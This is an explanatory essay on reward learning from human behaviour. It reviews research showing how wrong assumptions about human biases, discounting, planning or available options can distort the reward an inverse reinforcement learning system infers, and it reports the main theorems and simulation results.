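A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes near-optimal planning must infer that the student wanted some of this. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to distinguish systematic mistakes from noise. People usually underestimate how long work takes, so a model of random slips in choosing actions doesn't describe the error. A learner that assumes the wrong bias can also infer the wrong reward. If it assumes that the student overvalues the near future, it may infer that they enjoy writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that they can write it again.

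Any method that treats a reward as what the demonstrator wants needs a model of how that reward leads to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Every usable model will therefore be wrong somewhere, and it matters how much its errors distort the inferred reward.

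### When the way of planning is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without assuming a model of behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. The learner is given the exact policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

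Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it receives. For the demonstrator who always presses "move" in A and "stay" in B, three of the pairs are:

| Planner | Reward | The demonstrator on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π for any reward | 0 everywhere | Has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the usual button, 0 for the other | Likes pressing these buttons |
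| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the usual button, 0 for the other | Hates pressing these buttons and always does what they hate most |

Every pair of a planner p and a reward R also has an opposite pair that gives the same policy. The opposite pair is −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats each reward as its negative. For example, someone who loves B and plans perfectly to reach it behaves exactly like someone who hates B and plans perfectly to make themselves miserable, but an assistant that takes either person to B helps the first and harms the second.

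Observing these two people in more buildings doesn't distinguish them. If the buttons swap effects, for example, both press "stay" in A. Varying the settings reduces the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, but it doesn't reduce this ambiguity. An assistant is also left with almost no guarantee about its loss. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

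### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Scientists also face endless explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns the shortest program for any pair that fits into a program for π. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair. A program for π, in turn, needs only a few more lines, such as "give 1 for doing what π does", to become a program for any of the three pairs in the table. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Simplicity can't separate a pair from its opposite either, because a program that minimises is no longer than one that maximises.

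A sensible account of a person must include both their policy and how far each action fell short of what they wanted. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the three in the table. If they are wrong, the sensible pair is about as complex as the others, and its opposite still fits the behaviour equally well.

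The argument depends on the programming language. Making a program ten bits longer lowers its prior probability by a factor of about 1,000, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. But the designer would be building in their own view of what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. One possible assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the planner that seeks the worst outcome. Another is that we know what someone wants in a few tasks and can learn how they plan from those tasks.

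A third possibility is to look at how a decision was made. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the rewards are opposite. An observer who could see whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which reward she had, as long as they interpreted her calculation correctly.

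### How wrong a model can be

Suppose we accept a behavioural model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define when it is good enough. Let f be the assumed model and g the real one, so that the learner observes g(R) for the true reward R and returns a reward that gives the same policy under f. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

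1. whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the distance between R1 and R2 is at most ε;
2. whenever f(R1) = f(R2), the distance is also at most ε;
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
4. f and g are different.

The first condition limits the error in the learned reward. The second requires the method to work when the model is right, and the third ensures that the learner is never given behaviour its model rules out. The distance is the one introduced earlier, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. Any informative reward is 0.5 away from a trivial one.

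For Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, they prove that f is ε-robust exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that moves every reward by at most ε. The demonstrator's bias must therefore have the same effect on behaviour as a small change in the demonstrator's reward. A model that assumes exact optimality is not ε-robust for any small ε, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Optimal behaviour does not determine how the reward ranks the other policies, so the model violates the second condition even if the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

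Some errors in the assumed link are harmless. A wrong λ only rescales the reward inferred from a single record, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this result to a wrong Boltzmann temperature.

Small errors in the observed policy can be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model, including both noisy ones, no limit on the policy error guarantees a distance below 1. In the two rooms, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, someone whose reward is 0.01 higher in B heads for B 50.1% of the time, and someone whose reward is 0.01 lower there does so 49.9% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost identical behaviour. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward large without making any preference stronger.

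It would help to require the size of the reward, after shaping has been removed, to lie between two positive bounds. A small enough error in the policy would then cause only a small error in the reward. This is why strong preferences are safe from small errors. If a learner records 78% instead of 80%, the inferred difference between the rooms falls from 2.77 to 2.53, and B still has the higher reward.

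### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a learner will probably assume the wrong discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the real one, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, which is a slight overstatement because their formula puts orthogonal rewards 0.71 apart.

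The trouble comes from shaping terms that cancel under the assumed γ but not under the real one. Suppose the 80% demonstrator has γ = 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.9. It may return any reward of the form

log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.9E[v(s')].

Under the real γ, this reward makes heading for B better than heading for A by 1.39 − 0.4d, where d = v(B) − v(A). The learned reward therefore wrongly favours A when d is above 3.47. If the learner had assumed γ = 0.51, this would happen only when d exceeded 139. The theorem covers both cases because it allows rewards of any size. A learner that assumes reward depends only on the room still ranks B first here, although it finds a reward difference of 1.54 between B and A instead of 2.77.

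The same limit applies to an error in the transition probabilities if rewards can depend on the next state. This is because, as in the earlier gamble, two rewards with the same average under one set of probabilities can favour opposite actions under another. The limit applies whether the learner or the demonstrator has the probabilities wrong.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid these results, provided that the true reward is still among them.

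### People who change their minds

Behavioural research suggests that most people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so changing γ is not enough to describe them. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. Going home at any point earns 0.

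With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute person sticks to the plan anyway, a naive one buys the membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees that they would go home and never buys it. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and exact optimality has to explain the naive person's behaviour by inferring that they value an unused membership.

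Knowing the right model doesn't solve the problem completely. These two rewards lead all three types of person to the same choices, even in noisy versions of the models:

| Choice | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the results | 30 | 30 |

Suppose an assistant plans consistently for this person, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. The full plan is worth 8.9 under the original reward and −3.1 under the altered one, so the assistant recommends the gym under the original and staying at home under the altered one. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any task that always ends, every reward has an alternative that explains the same behaviour but leads to a different recommendation, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to the next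 step. They leave open what happens when the learner also assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

### Simulated biases

Testing these methods on people is difficult because nobody knows a person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, add that asking people for their rewards doesn't solve this, because interpreting the answers also requires a model of people. They simulated biased demonstrators instead.

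Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, a lower discount factor produces short-sightedness, and distorted transition probabilities produce optimism or an illusion of control. The main tests used 20 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. A Bayesian learner observed up to 30 steps, and they measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward.

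A learner that treated a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. The learner concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

When the learner knew the exact bias, the result was the opposite. Every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a demonstrator who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner learned almost nothing about which one was true. A demonstrator who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner then typically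 raised the probability of the true reward from 25% to about 50%.

Biases can therefore be informative, but a learner has to identify them. In many cases, Chan and colleagues' learner still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour when it knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

### Learning the bias from data

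Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across many tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner had the true reward for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, it had no true rewards, but its network started as a near-optimal planner and then adapted to the demonstrator.

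They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids. Six were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic in a naive or sophisticated way, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results within each group gives:

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise |
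|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts near-optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learns from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

Without noise, learning the bias was no better on average than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. Learning the bias helped most when the demonstrator was both biased and noisy. For the noisy naive demonstrator, learning the bias with known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption.

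They conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs what it gains by learning. The last row supports this for demonstrators without noise. But the exact planner fails badly on noisy demonstrators, so its advantage depends on knowing that there is no noise.

The version that learned from scratch illustrates the impossibility result because it learned to predict the behaviour without learning the demonstrator's reward. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in new mazes with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal. But planning with its inferred reward earned 3% of the maximum, compared with 89% for the other version.

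### Options the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packets and high prices.

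Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across four grids with lava and a goal. The robot made its inferences with the wrong set of possible routes, and they measured how much reward it lost compared with using the right set. Each row is the average of 24 tests:

| Who has the best route available | Robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Too small | 0.04 |
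| Person and robot | Too large | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Partly overlapping | 0.00 |
| Robot only | Too large | 0.23 |
| Robot only | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, and a few very large losses, up to 24.7, account for the high average in the last row. In the worst cases, every route the person considered was bad, and the one they chose was the worst in the robot's set. The robot then learned the opposite of the person's true preferences, for instance that they liked lava and long routes.

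Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume too many options rather than too few. If the robot's set contains everything the person considered, the person's choice will usually be better than at least one other option in it. This doesn't help in the peanut example, because the shopper noticed only one packet, the worse of the two.

### Which remedies address which errors

Richer behavioural models correct only for known biases. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning that account for hyperbolic discounting and risk aversion, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that such models can help even when their parameters are slightly off.

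Comparisons address different errors. When a person chooses between two trajectories, the learner knows what the options were, so the shopper's problem disappears if the person looks at both. The person also doesn't have to plan, which removes mistakes like the student's misjudged schedule, although they may still give too much weight to the near future. Combining comparisons with demonstrations gives the learner evidence that doesn't all depend on the same assumption. A few comparisons may not be enough, though. In Lazzati and Metelli's driving example, five comparisons and a demonstration left it unclear which way Alice preferred to steer.

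To use stated preferences to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, we need to assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want. Speaking is also behaviour, and a demonstrator who always acts against their own interests could say they like B when they hate it. Assuming that people are mostly truthful is much weaker than assuming that they plan optimally, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

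Moderate errors may do little harm even though Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to errors of any size, and this seems contradictory mainly because the two claims concern different sets of rewards. The theorems cover every reward, including those with enormous shaping terms. Chan and colleagues allowed only 64 rewards, all of which depended on the current state, and Shah and colleagues also ruled out rewards for actions. Such restrictions exclude most of the rewards that make a small error in γ damaging. They protect much less against using the wrong kind of model. Even with only 64 rewards, Chan and colleagues' learner could end up further from the truth than its prior when it treated a bias as noise.
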